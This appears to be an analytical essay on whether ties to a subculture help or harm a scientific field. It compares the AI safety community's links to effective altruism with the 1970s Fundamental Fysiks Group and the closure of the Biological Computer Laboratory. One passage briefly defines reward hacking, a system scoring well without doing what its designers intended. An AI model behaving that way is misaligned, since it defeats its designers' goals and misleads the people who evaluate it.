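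That difference is roughly what one would expect if the community's outlook influenced which questions researchers choose, though the overlap suggests that it does not determine all of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against assuming that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism. Part of the confusion may come from the field itself. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that defining AI safety simply by its aim of reducing harm conflicts with how its researchers and organisations often talk about it.

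### The price of criticism

If members of a community are afraid to disagree, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. When Cremer and Kemp published their paper, they said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. It had gone through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers. Some senior scholars had tried to stop it, mostly for fear of offending funders, and had told the pair privately that criticising leading effective altruists could put their funding at risk.

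The two did not know whether that fear was justified, but fear of losing money can silence people even if the donors would never have withdrawn their funding. Several effective altruists privately thanked the pair for writing what they would not have dared to write themselves.

Others in the community behaved much better. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. After publication, one effective altruist offered to fund more criticism of the movement's ideas and asked for suggestions. Another engaged with the proposal for more democratic control but rejected it, arguing that donors who needed wide agreement could never back neglected causes or long shots. In 2024 the paper reappeared as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

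This counts against the idea that the community suppresses all criticism, but it is only partly reassuring, because people who decided against writing a critical paper leave no record, and a critic who accepts a grant from the movement still depends on its donors. Cremer and Kemp wanted more independent sources of funding, which would help even if every current donor were open-minded.

Safety researchers at AI companies also face pressure from their employers. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people took on. Another former employee, a researcher, said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Companies have a commercial reason to play down the dangers, and this would not necessarily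 cancel out any tendency in the safety community to exaggerate them.

### Where an idea comes from

Even if the critics are right about all of this, it would not follow that advanced AI is safe. An idea's origin does not show that it is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and critics of AI use that concept just as others do.

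In September 2026, the journalist Josh Marshall (2026) wrote in Talking Points Memo about effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism after learning that Jacob Coxon, whose warning had set off a wave of alarm about AI, had spent formative years among rationalists in London. He considers at least their popular versions a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who expect AI to wipe out humanity come from that world. But he says one cannot conclude from this that AI is fine.

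Marshall also says he isn't qualified to judge the danger himself. Most outsiders aren't either, so they have to decide how much to trust the people giving the warnings. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and that researchers are three times as likely to warn of the danger if it is real than if it isn't. Hearing their warning should raise his estimate to 25%. If he then learns that they would have given the same warning either way, because all their friends believe it, his estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero.

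The origin of a belief matters when the only evidence is somebody's word, but much less when the evidence is an experiment that other people can repeat. The critics' argument therefore applies more to predictions about superintelligence than to published tests of how a model behaves, provided that outsiders actually repeat those tests.

The worry is also more credible if people outside the community reach it. Norbert Wiener did in 1960. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer". In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, already an established academic, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Neither man's opinion proves that the danger is real, but Wiener at least cannot have picked up the worry from the LessWrong subculture, which did not yet exist.

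Some present-day critics also accept part of the worry. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) finds gaps in longtermism and effective altruism when applied to the social and political effects of AI. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the attention that superintelligence gets while existing systems already need governing.

### Second-order cybernetics and its audience

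Second-order cyberneticians faced a similar charge of talking mainly to themselves. In his online notes *Cybernetics* (1996), Cosma Shalizi wrote that cybernetics had dissolved into other sciences. Its useful ideas, such as feedback, were now shared by fields like neurobiology. What remained included "a peculiarly navel-gazing sub-sect of systems theory", almost certainly a reference to the second-order branch.

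In 2021 Shalizi called these notes "a little harsh". He thought he might have been unfair in believing that other fields had absorbed the useful ideas wherever they needed them, but he did not take back the remark about navel-gazing.

Ranulph Glanville, who had worked on second-order cybernetics for thirty years and called it his "grand passion", was nearly as severe. In Glanville (2000), *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, he wrote that cyberneticians were isolated from each other and from people who disagreed with them. He accused the field, himself included, of self-righteousness and of shutting others out.

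Glanville's best example was Kevin Warwick, who headed the only university department of cybernetics in Britain. Warwick worked on advanced control systems. Glanville said that Warwick did not know about second-order ideas, and admitted that he himself knew equally little about Warwick's work. The two groups published in different journals and went to different conferences. When a colleague told Bill Hillier, a research director at University College London, that a new course needed some cybernetics, Hillier replied that he thought the subject had died years ago.

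Glanville repeated an explanation he had heard for the field's first decline, that people had promoted cybernetics as the answer to everything and it had then failed to deliver. He did not blame the counterculture. The isolation he described in 2000 came partly from how cyberneticians treated each other. Their subject may also have encouraged it, since he thought second-order cybernetics should look after the field's own concepts, which he compared to polishing a jewel. There is good evidence that the field was insular, but Shalizi and Glanville give no reason to think that the counterculture caused this.

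Insularity also has different consequences in AI safety. Second-order cyberneticians struggled to reach even the head of a cybernetics department, so any mistakes they made would mostly have misled one another. AI companies and governments consult safety researchers and sometimes act on what they say, possibly before anyone outside the community has checked it.

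## The view that results and institutions decide a field's standing

Ties to a subculture may matter much less than either of the previous views assumes. Researchers adopt results they can use, whoever produced them, and a field lasts if its members can find jobs, students and money. If so, whether a field survives or shrinks depends on its results and secure posts, however respectable or embarrassing its associates are. The retraction studies give this some support, since company scientists hardly cut their citations to research related to fraudulent work.

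A subculture may even help a field. When universities and journals lose interest in a question, few people can earn a living studying it, and it may survive only among those who don't mind looking strange.

### What a new movement needs

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, asked when a new field or school of thought is likely to gain followers, prestige and a stable home. They studied groups pursuing a research programme that other scholars resist, and treated them much like political movements. They proposed four conditions:

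1. High-status scholars are unhappy with the mainstream. One example, according to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the sociologist Talcott Parsons gave rise to a new school called ethnomethodology.
2. The movement can get resources such as jobs, money, prestige and places to publish. Women's studies gained these when universities began creating degree programmes for it in the 1970s.
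3. Its members have places to meet possible recruits. The Macy conferences put Norbert Wiener's ideas in front of anthropologists and psychologists.
4. Its members present their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field. Wiener and his colleagues described purpose as a kind of feedback, which engineers already understood.

The first condition makes a movement more likely to appear, and the other three make it more likely to succeed. None of them concerns whether a movement's associates are respectable, but a subculture tie can still matter by affecting one of the four. For example, a guru's money might support a physicist for a year and later leave him without a university post. The theory therefore gives four places to look for the harms and benefits of such ties.

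Frickel himself doubts that a field's standing depends mainly on its results. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed him in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. Frickel said it was largely a mistake to think that the best new ideas drive science, and that good ideas are necessary but win when their supporters build networks and alliances.

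Frickel and Gross drew the four conditions from case studies and did not claim to have examined every movement. A blog post, *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), objects that the conditions are generalisations about helpful circumstances and explain little about how any particular movement succeeded. The fourth condition is also hard to test, because it is much easier to say that a movement presented its ideas well after it has succeeded than before.

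### Physicists without jobs

*How the Hippies Saved Physics*, a 2011 book by the MIT historian and physicist David Kaiser, describes the best-known case of a subculture helping a science. After the Second World War, American physicists turned to practical work such as the transistor and largely ignored the meaning of quantum mechanics. A popular motto was "shut up and calculate". Funding later ran short, and Kaiser told MIT News, in *Hippie days*, that no field had grown faster than physics after the war and none "crashed harder in the 1970s".

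In May 1975 two graduate students at Berkeley, Elizabeth Rauscher and George Weissmann, started a discussion group called the Fundamental Fysiks Group, which met on Friday afternoons at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. Most members had doctorates, but many lacked secure academic jobs. Many hoped that quantum physics would explain telepathy or the power to move objects by thought.

The group's ties to the counterculture were very close. Some members lived partly on money from leaders of the "human potential" movement, a branch of 1970s self-help culture. MathBlog names Werner Erhard, who ran the self-improvement seminars known as est, as one of the group's backers. In 1976 the Esalen Institute, a centre of the New Age movement on the Californian coast, held its first workshop on physics and consciousness. Viteritti writes in a review of *How the Hippies Saved Physics* that Esalen provided cushions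 instead of chairs, along with hot tubs, incense and LSD.

The group's main interest was a theorem that the Irish physicist John Bell had published in 1964. Physicists can entangle two particles, so that measurements on one are correlated with measurements on the other, however far apart they are. One natural explanation is that the particles leave with matching instructions, like a pair of gloves posted to different cities. Whoever finds the left glove in one parcel knows at once that the other parcel holds the right glove.

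Bell proved that if the particles carry such instructions and nothing done to one affects the other, the correlations cannot exceed a certain strength. Quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations, so an experiment could test the explanation.

John Clauser carried out the first such experiment at the Berkeley laboratory, and the results favoured quantum mechanics. He published it in 1972 and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2022. The group, which he later joined, gave him an audience, but it first met three years after he published the experiment, and a reviewer in Books & Culture notes that his work proceeded independently of the "hippies".

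### A useful mistake

The group has a better claim to a discovery that began with an error by another member, Nick Herbert. He wanted to use entanglement to send messages faster than light.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled photons. Alice can measure her photon's polarisation in one of two ways, and her choice affects the state of Bob's photon. She cannot use this to send a message, because Bob's single result looks random whichever measurement she chose. Herbert proposed using a laser to make many copies of Bob's photon before Bob measured it. The copies would all give the same result if Alice had made the same kind of measurement as Bob, but would split about evenly between the two results if she had made the other kind. Bob could therefore tell at once which measurement she had chosen. Herbert called the scheme FLASH, for "First Laser-Amplified Superluminal Hookup".

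Ortigoso (2017), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, lists what was odd about Herbert's paper. Herbert had no academic affiliation, gave a post office box as his address, thanked Esalen and said openly that he wanted to signal faster than light. Ortigoso thinks most editors would have rejected the paper right away, but *Foundations of Physics* sent it to two referees.

One referee, GianCarlo Ghirardi, recommended rejecting Herbert's paper. His report, which *Optical Quantum Cloning* dates to April 1981, contained a special case of the proof that others would soon publish. The other referee, Asher Peres, recommended publication. He later explained in *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* that he knew the paper had to be wrong because it contradicted relativity. But Herbert's argument did not use relativity, so the mistake had to be elsewhere, and Peres thought physicists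 would learn something by finding it.

The paper appeared in 1982. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek soon replied in *Nature*, and Dennis Dieks in *Physics Letters*. The journals received the two replies six days apart. Both showed that Herbert's copying machine was impossible because no device can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

The proof is short. A photon can be in a combination of two states, and quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a device's effect on a combination is the same combination of its effects on each state. Let *V* stand for a vertically polarised photon and *H* for a horizontally polarised one. Suppose a machine copies both correctly, so that *V* becomes *VV* and *H* becomes *HH*. If someone puts in a photon in the combination *aV* + *bH*, linearity means that the machine must produce

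*aVV* + *bHH*

But two true copies of that photon would be

(*aV* + *bH*)(*aV* + *bH*) = *a*²*VV* + *ab*(*VH* + *HV*) + *b*²*HH*

These match only if *a* or *b* is zero. A machine that copies vertical and horizontal photons perfectly must therefore fail on every combination of the two.

The theorem later became important for secure communication, because an eavesdropper cannot keep a perfect copy of an unknown quantum signal and send the original on undisturbed. Ghirardi (2013), in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*, says it plays a fundamental role in quantum cryptography and quantum computing, and agrees that Herbert's mistake prompted the theorem. *Arrival-time distributions as a probe of the preferred foliation* (2026), which proposes a new scheme for faster-than-light signalling, also credits Herbert with directly stimulating the theorem.

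### Who got the credit

The theorem did not immediately make quantum information an important field. According to Ortigoso, other researchers had cited the *Nature* paper only 29 times after ten years, and Dieks's paper 11 times. Citations rose sharply around 1998, after other important papers in the field had appeared, including one suggesting that imperfect copying was possible.

James Park had already proved the theorem in 1970, in the first issue of the journal that later published Herbert. By 2017 his paper had 11 citations, none for the proof. Around 1970 Stephen Wiesner also designed unforgeable banknotes. His design relied on the fact that quantum states cannot be copied, but he did not prove it. A computing journal rejected his paper, which was not published until 1983.

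The cases of Park and Herbert are some of the best evidence for the view that social ties matter little. Park had a conventional academic training and had studied under one of the journal's editors, and nothing in Ortigoso's account links him to the counterculture. Nobody noticed his proof, although it was correct. Herbert thanked Esalen and got the physics wrong, but he helped to start a line of research. If social ties decided which ideas received attention, one would expect Park's work to have been noticed and Herbert's to have been ignored.

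But there are other reasons why physicists overlooked Park. His proof was a step in an argument about something else, and he mentioned it in neither the abstract nor the conclusions. He also disagreed with the orthodox view of quantum measurement, which Ortigoso thinks may have counted against him. Herbert was lucky to get Peres as a referee. If both referees had been like Ghirardi, the journal would probably have rejected his paper.

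Wootters, Zurek and Dieks got the main credit, while Herbert's group stayed on the margins of physics and split up in 1979. Ties to a subculture may therefore harm people's careers more than their ideas. This could still hurt a new field, because it needs people to build careers in it as well as ideas.

### What reviewers dispute

In a review of *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, Schweber (2011) says Kaiser makes three main claims: that the group made room again for open speculation in physics, that it rescued Bell's theorem from a decade of obscurity, and that its interest in telepathy and entanglement led to the no-cloning theorem and so strengthened quantum encryption.

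Silvan Schweber, a physicist and historian, accepts that Herbert prompted the theorem but thinks the group's link to encryption is much more tenuous. He also denies that Bell's work was obscure before 1975. Clauser and three colleagues had proposed a test of it in 1969, the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner had written about it in 1970, and a 350-page survey of related theories had come out in 1973. A Swiss foundation had also begun sending a newsletter about it to a private mailing list, partly because mainstream journals were reluctant to publish such work. Some of the people working on the question were therefore established academics who did not depend on the counterculture.

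Jack Sarfatti, a member of the group, replied to Schweber in *Notes on the hippies who saved physics* (Sarfatti, 2013). He said statistics in Kaiser's book showed that the theorem had been obscure. He also said Herbert had been a core member from the start, not a peripheral one as Schweber had written, and recalled that Schweber and others had discouraged his own interest in the subject when he was a student. Sarfatti has an obvious stake in the dispute, but he and Schweber may both be partly right, because a theorem can be well known to a few specialists and unknown to most physicists.

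The claim that the group changed how physicists work has less support. A reviewer in Times Higher Education found the arguments for it "much less convincing" than the rest of the book.

In a 2011 blog post on *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, Peter Woit mentions an episode that counts against the view that ties hardly matter. From 1977 Erhard ran a series of physics conferences with two well-regarded theorists, Sidney Coleman and Roman Jackiw. Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten all came to the first, so est's involvement did not keep eminent physicists away. But Witten later wanted nothing to do with Erhard, which was one reason the series ended. String theory was becoming important by then, and nobody would have taken a conference on it seriously without Witten.

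This is a clear case of shunning, since Witten objected to the host, not the physics. Erhard lost his conferences as a result, but string theory did well without them. An established field can usually find another venue, but a new one may not.

### Who kept AI safety going

AI safety's supporters can make a similar argument. Before AI companies and governments took much interest, people in or near effective altruism and the rationalist community funded and did much of the work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money helped train people who then found work in AI companies,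 universities, think tanks and the federal government.

AI safety met most of Frickel and Gross's conditions. It had high-status supporters such as Stuart Russell, donors who provided money, and forums that supplied recruits. It also described its concerns in terms that suited other researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, turned fears about superintelligence into five machine learning problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A researcher could work on reward hacking without holding a view on human extinction.

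Many AI researchers were willing to support the general aim. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that several thousand of them signed the principles for beneficial AI from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. But signing a statement takes little effort, and *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent" field. It had regular workshops at the large AI conferences, but people were still arguing about whether the harms its researchers feared would ever occur.

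In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), genetics researcher Nadav Brandes told AFP that without the early pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He at first found the movement's interest in AI slightly off-putting, but now thinks he was wrong.

"Nobody" is probably too strong. Wiener's warning came long before the movement, and engineers would have run into reward hacking eventually because it spoils their products. Someone would probably have proved the no-cloning theorem without Herbert too, since Park already had and Ghirardi nearly did. It seems safer to say that the community brought AI safety research forward by some years and had trained people ready when companies began hiring. That could matter a great deal if there is little time to make AI safe.

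Academic approval also became less necessary because AI research moved into companies. Transformer points out that a university could have afforded to train an early language model, but OpenAI made the GPT breakthrough in 2018. Since then, safety researchers whom computer science departments would not hire have often been able to work elsewhere.

In AI safety, however, it is hard to separate the field's institutions from its ties to a subculture. The counterculture gave a few physicists money and a place to meet, but physics had its own departments and journals. In AI safety, the subculture's donors and forums were for years among the field's main institutions. The claim that money and academic posts decided the field's standing is therefore partly a claim about its subculture ties.

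### The groups that nobody remembers

In a *Wall Street Journal* review quoted on the website of *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, John Gribbin concluded that it is always useful to have a few mavericks at the fringes of science. But we remember the Fundamental Fysiks Group because some of the physics worked, so judging mavericks in general by that group is survivorship bias. If twenty groups of underemployed scientists met in the 1970s to discuss strange ideas and one prompted a theorem, a historian would probably write about that one, and readers would learn that a subculture can help a science but not how often it does.

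The group's own record has the same problem. Its members also hoped to explain telepathy and even to contact the spirits of the dead, and none of this led to a theorem. Woit thinks the natural end point of their work was a "much larger swamp of dubious claims about quantum physics" rather than quantum information. Kaiser is open about this, and Crull (2012) notes in *How the Hippies Saved Physics, Part 3* that he says unconventional methods don't guarantee profound results.

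Frickel and Gross tried to reduce the bias by paying particular attention to failed movements, which help show what would have happened to the successful ones under worse conditions. But nobody seems to know how many movements there have been. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to count them across disciplines and over long periods, but was still working out how to collect the data.

Brandes's praise for the pioneers has a similar weakness. AFP met him at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Someone who was still put off by the movement would be unlikely to attend.

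AI safety's survival is also weaker evidence of good research than the survival of the no-cloning theorem. Any physicist can check the theorem in a few lines, and it would have lasted without donors. A field with rich and loyal donors can last for years whether or not its main predictions are right. Its survival is evidence of good research only to the extent that it would have lost its money and recruits if the research had been bad.

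## Whether the counterculture cost cybernetics its standing

The Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois, the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s, also had a generous patron, the US Air Force. It closed within a few years of losing Air Force support. By then its director, Heinz von Foerster, was teaching courses full of student radicals and writing for the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Few scientific laboratories can have been closer to the counterculture, so if such ties seriously damaged cybernetics anywhere, they should have done so at the BCL.

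### A laboratory that lived on grants

Von Foerster opened the BCL on 1 January 1958 as a division of the university's electrical engineering department. Many of its early projects were machines that imitated the senses. Hutchinson's *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world* describes the numa-rete, which graduate student Paul Weston built from an array of photocells. It could count a handful of irregular objects placed on it. Its parts all worked at once, whereas a conventional computer took one step at a time, and its circuits followed a simplified model of nerve cells.

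NBC invited Weston and von Foerster to demonstrate the numa-rete on national television. Von Foerster also used mathematics he had developed for blood cell research to model world population. His formula, published in *Science* in 1960, predicted an infinite population on 13 November of a year in the 2020s. This caused a minor scandal, although Müller (2008), in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, notes that population figures matched the formula for a long time afterwards.

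The money for all this came from outside the university. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller 2000) lists 25 grants between 1958 and 1974. Fifteen came from the Air Force, including eleven from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and the Navy and the Army funded one each. The university contributed so little that even a secretary's wages had to come from grants. The department therefore had little reason to object to what von Foerster did, but it was also not used to paying for it.

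The same list shows that the lab's civilian support began to shrink early. Its last grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) ended in December 1963, and its last from the National Institutes of Health in April 1966. NASA and the federal Office of Education later paid for one project each. The list does not record whether the lab asked the two science agencies for more money, so they may not have turned it down. Air Force money may have been easier to get. Either way, the lab came to rely on the military before it had any known dealings with the counterculture.

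### Heinz's seminar

In the spring of 1968, students asked von Foerster and the composer Herbert Brün for a course on heuristics, the study of how people, animals and machines find and solve problems. Von Foerster recruited other teachers, including the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana and John Lilly, known for his work on dolphins. Seventy students enrolled that autumn. Similar courses ran for years under different titles, and students called them all "Heinz's seminar".

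The students ended the first course by producing *The Whole University Catalog* (1969), an unofficial guide to the university modelled on Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* (1968). They sold it for a dollar and gave the profits to a university programme for educational opportunity. It contained a survey in which 114 people listed their skills and interests, including "LSD", "beat the system" and "finding Nirvana".

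Parents' groups protested about obscenity and drugs, and a state legislator had von Foerster called to a hearing to answer for his students' work. Hutchinson says the lab had by then become a refuge for draft resisters, antiwar activists and people with drug addictions, as well as for women who found it more welcoming than other engineering labs. The department's news service, ECE Illinois, has since called the lab "a hive of the campus counterculture".

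Brand remembers Bateson introducing him to von Foerster. But *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design* (Dubberly and Pangaro, 2015) also cites the historian Bruce Clarke, who says von Foerster sent Brand a copy of the students' catalogue and Brand then asked him to write for the *Whole Earth Catalog*. If Clarke is right, the connection began in 1969 at the earliest.

The opening pages of the *Whole Earth Catalog* included von Foerster's review of *Laws of Form*, a book by the mathematician George Spencer-Brown, and recommended Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Brand's foundation, POINT, later gave the BCL its last grant, for the year beginning in September 1973.

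Cybernetics had reached bohemian circles before any of this. Brand recalled that the artists he worked with in New York between 1961 and 1964 were reading Wiener closely. But scientists cannot choose their readers, and a grant officer in Washington would hardly have noticed what a New York artists' collective was reading. It was much harder to miss a catalogue that was full of drug references, had the lab behind it and was followed by a hearing.

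### How the Air Force money ended

The Air Force kept funding the BCL after *The Whole University Catalog* came out, so if it objected to the lab's students, it did not act on that quickly. Two new Air Force grants, one for von Foerster and one for the philosopher Gotthard Günther, started on 1 October 1969, a year after the first heuristics course began. Another followed in October 1970 and ran for two years.

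Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* traces the crisis to the Air Force office's Directorate of Information Sciences in Washington, where Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson had supported unusual research at several universities. Both lost their positions, and the directorate was gone by the summer of 1970. Swanson had been planning a new centre for cognitive science at the University of Georgia, and the BCL group was to take part.

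Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher at Georgia, lost his funding in the same upheaval. His contract ended in December 1969, and the office had promised him by phone that it would be renewed with more money and at least one more staff member. On 6 January he came back from holiday and learned by telegram that there was no money at all. He had three other people on the payroll. He believed the purge happened mainly because Wooster and Swanson were civilians in a military office.

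Nothing in Müller's account links him to student catalogues or hearings, yet he had the same sponsor as von Foerster and lost his money at about the time the BCL's troubles began, as one would expect if the cause lay with the sponsor. But he belonged to the same intellectual circle, so a sponsor who had tired of the ideas might also have dropped both men.

The Mansfield Amendment, proposed by Senator Mike Mansfield, made it much harder to find another military sponsor. It took effect in 1969–70 and limited military funding to research with direct military uses. Until then the Air Force and Navy had spent heavily on basic research, and the BCL had never supplied anything that the military used or valued. Müller calls the effect paradoxical because opponents of the Vietnam War had wanted to limit the military's reach, but the rule spared war-related research and hurt other work.

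Student protest therefore contributed indirectly to the loss. Umpleby describes the amendment as an attempt to reduce campus unrest. At Illinois, nine thousand people marched against the war in October 1969. But the amendment applied to every university laboratory, whatever its members thought of the protests. Turning radicals away would not have helped von Foerster, because he still would have had no military use to offer the Air Force.

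In July 1970 he wrote to Günther that he was in Washington nearly every second week looking for new money, but officials kept closing off the old sources. He said everyone there was afraid of being fired or transferred, and he called the place "a madhouse full of paranoiacs" whose paranoia was justified. A month later Günther learned that the Air Force would not support his next proposal.

### What the lab asked for next

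Other military-funded groups also had to look for new sponsors after 1970, and some found them. The ties to the counterculture could have made civilian agencies less willing to take over the lab's funding from the Air Force. The results below come from comparing Müller's list of the lab's main proposals with his list of its grants.

| Date | Sponsor | Project | Sum requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
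| July 1970 | Office of Education | Storing and retrieving information | $139,000 | No new grant |
| August 1970 | Air Force | Computer systems that people could question directly | $69,875 for the first year | Grant until September 1972 |
| October 1971 | NSF | Planning for public computer systems | Not listed | No grant |
| February 1972 | NSF | Computer system to help citizens solve social problems | $917,841 over four years | No grant |
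| June 1972 | Air Force | New kinds of information processing | $99,906 | No grant |
| June 1973 | POINT | The book *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* | $16,000 | Grant for one year |

By August 1972 von Foerster had one secretary left and was paying her salary and the lab's other expenses himself. In May 1973 he visited the last government office that had not refused him and learned that it would not help either. Brand's foundation then provided less than 2% of what the lab had requested from the NSF the year before.

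The large NSF proposal was the lab's best chance. The proposed system would have let people ask questions in ordinary language from terminals near their homes and workplaces. It would have replied with an answer or a further question that led towards one, and added the user's question to its database. Müller compares these plans to early, non-commercial ideas of what became the internet. The NSF had invited research on "national needs", and von Foerster later rated the lab's chances of success as "extremely good".

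Reviewers of the lab's proposals disagreed, and Müller quotes from several of their anonymous reports. A specialist in the physiology of perception doubted that the proposed machines could cope with what was already known about the human mind. A computer expert wanted a different programming language. A third reviewer, probably a social scientist, could not see how studying cognition would be useful to society. A fourth, writing in 1972, found the idea "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

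None of these excerpts mentions students, drugs or catalogues. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that the lab lost its grants because of its ties to the counterculture. A reviewer who disliked hippies would probably not have said so in a report, and the fourth reviewer's outburst could have had almost any cause. Müller also chose the excerpts, and he wrote his history with von Foerster's help.

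The first three complaints are better explained by the proposal's mix of disciplines. Each reviewer judged it by the standards of his own field and found it lacking. When a project draws on physiology, programming and social science, experts in all three can object, and there may be nobody who feels able to defend the whole.

The Air Force proposal of June 1972 is slight evidence that von Foerster's name had become a problem. It went out under Weston's name, although von Foerster was a co-author and had put his own name on most of the earlier proposals. Müller does not explain why. Weston's expertise in the subject might be reason enough. Even if von Foerster did think his name would hurt the proposal, the reason could as easily have been his philosophy or his repeated failed applications as his students.

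### The rival down the hall

According to Müller, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers turned against cybernetics and competed sharply with it for research funds. Müller takes the fourth reviewer's knowledge of Terry Winograd's and Seymour Papert's work as a sign of closeness to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where AI research was strong. Hutchinson says that military and civilian money was already moving to AI, robotics, computer science and cognitive science, fields that put cybernetic ideas to more immediate use.

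This rivalry was older than the counterculture. Maturana had worked at MIT around 1959 and already had a difficult relationship with the laboratory of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He thought AI researchers imitated descriptions of living things without understanding the things themselves. The BCL had offered its own programme, "bionics", as an alternative to AI, and Müller accepts that AI proved more successful in the long run.

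Competition from AI also helps explain why the BCL could not replace its lost grants. The Mansfield Amendment ended one kind of funding, but at least one agency still had money for research on minds and machines. By 1972 an official who wanted to support such research could choose AI, which had working programs and clear applications. The BCL had prototypes from the early 1960s, and its later work on computing with meaning had never led to a commercial product.

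The lab's own research had changed in the meantime. Müller estimates that useful results made up more of its output in the early years than later, when von Foerster turned towards the theory of knowledge. Müller dates this turn to the mid-1960s, when von Foerster visited Maturana in Santiago and then invited him to Illinois, which counts against blaming the students for it, as critics of the counterculture might. Hutchinson thinks the early machines had led to the turn by raising the question of what cognition is.

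The students probably had more influence on the lab's later interest in social problems. A proposal for a "citizen–society problem solving interface" suits a campus in revolt much better than a machine for counting objects does. But it also fits the NSF's call for research on national needs, and von Foerster badly needed the money. That makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from his students and how much from his search for a sponsor.

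### Losses that came before the hippies

The BCL was only one laboratory, and American cybernetics had begun to split well before 1968, the year of the first heuristics course. Müller dates the start of its division into separate branches to 1953, when the Macy conferences ended. Margaret Mead had hoped the conferences would lead to real research across disciplines. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said in 1968.

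Wiener's break with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch was another early loss. By the time the BCL was running, both men had laboratories at MIT but had largely stopped working together. The break may help explain why MIT, which had most of the founders' prestige, did not become a lasting home for the field. It is a much weaker explanation for the BCL's closure, since the lab did its most celebrated work and received most of its grants after the break.

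Cybernetics also had no agreed definition. Müller points out that neither Wiener, in the book that named the field, nor later textbooks settled on one. When von Foerster and his students compiled *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* in 1974, they printed four definitions. One contributor called cybernetics the science of effective organisation, and another proposed using it as a heuristic for nearly any problem. A third, the biologist Francisco Varela, thought it concerned human purposes and said a cell had no cybernetics.

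A department needs to decide what to teach and whom to hire, which is difficult for a subject that might be about anything. Umpleby adds that established disciplines often see such subjects as a threat. He cites a dissertation by Eric Dent, who found that the systems sciences had expanded ordinary science in eight directions, such as circular causality and the role of the observer. Each group had picked a different combination, so they never agreed on the main questions.

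Popularity may have made this worse. Wiener's *Cybernetics* became a bestseller, to his surprise, although much of it was technical. In the fourth definition in the 1974 volume, Robert Galambos mocked the excitement. He wrote that biologists had thought of animals as machines with controls since 1751, so only Wiener's word was new to them, and that the word had since led to a great deal of talk "by non- and quasi-biologists".

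Galambos was discounting cybernetics because of its followers, but those followers were enthusiastic amateurs who had been gathering since Wiener's book came out in 1948, twenty years before von Foerster's students made their catalogue. A scientist who already thought cybernetics was a fad could have thought less of it even without its ties to the counterculture.

The American Society for Cybernetics had troubles of its own. In the early 1970s its officers fell out with its journal's publisher, and an arbitrator sided with the publisher. The journal continued without the society and printed mainly engineering papers, while the society's members were moving towards biology and social science. Then a conflict among the officers in Washington led to a rival association in Philadelphia. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s.

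None of these disputes seems to have involved the counterculture, but they left the field without a working society just as it lost its main laboratory, the BCL. The BCL's former members went to the meetings of a general systems society instead.

Müller writes that the BCL declined only because it lacked funding, but that cybernetics as a whole was in question intellectually as well as financially by the mid-1970s. His explanation for the field is more convincing. "Only" is too strong even for the lab, because agencies had reasons for refusing to fund it, and the surviving reviews suggest that some experts thought the work was poor or unworkable.

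### Cause or refuge

Von Foerster probably did lose some goodwill at his own university because of the ties. Müller says that conflicts with the administration began in the late 1960s, and the hearing must have embarrassed the department. In the summer of 1974, von Foerster told the department's head, Edward Jordan, that he meant to retire, and Jordan reportedly sighed with relief. The university found no successor and closed the lab over the next two years.

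This is the best evidence that the counterculture did harm, and it comes third-hand, from a letter in which von Foerster's wife Mai repeated what he had told her. Jordan also had other reasons to be relieved. The BCL had no money and was an odd fit in a department of electrical engineers. Jordan had long been patient with it. He wrote the foreword to the proceedings of its 1961 symposium, was listed as an applicant on the NSF proposal three years after the students' catalogue, and gave von Foerster two large rooms after his retirement.

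The university did not stop the courses either. Von Foerster taught one on ecology in 1970, another on cognition in 1971–72 and a third on cybernetics in 1973–74, and each led to another student publication. An administration that wanted to get rid of the counterculture could presumably have cancelled them, but it could also have just waited for the lab to close when the grants ran out.

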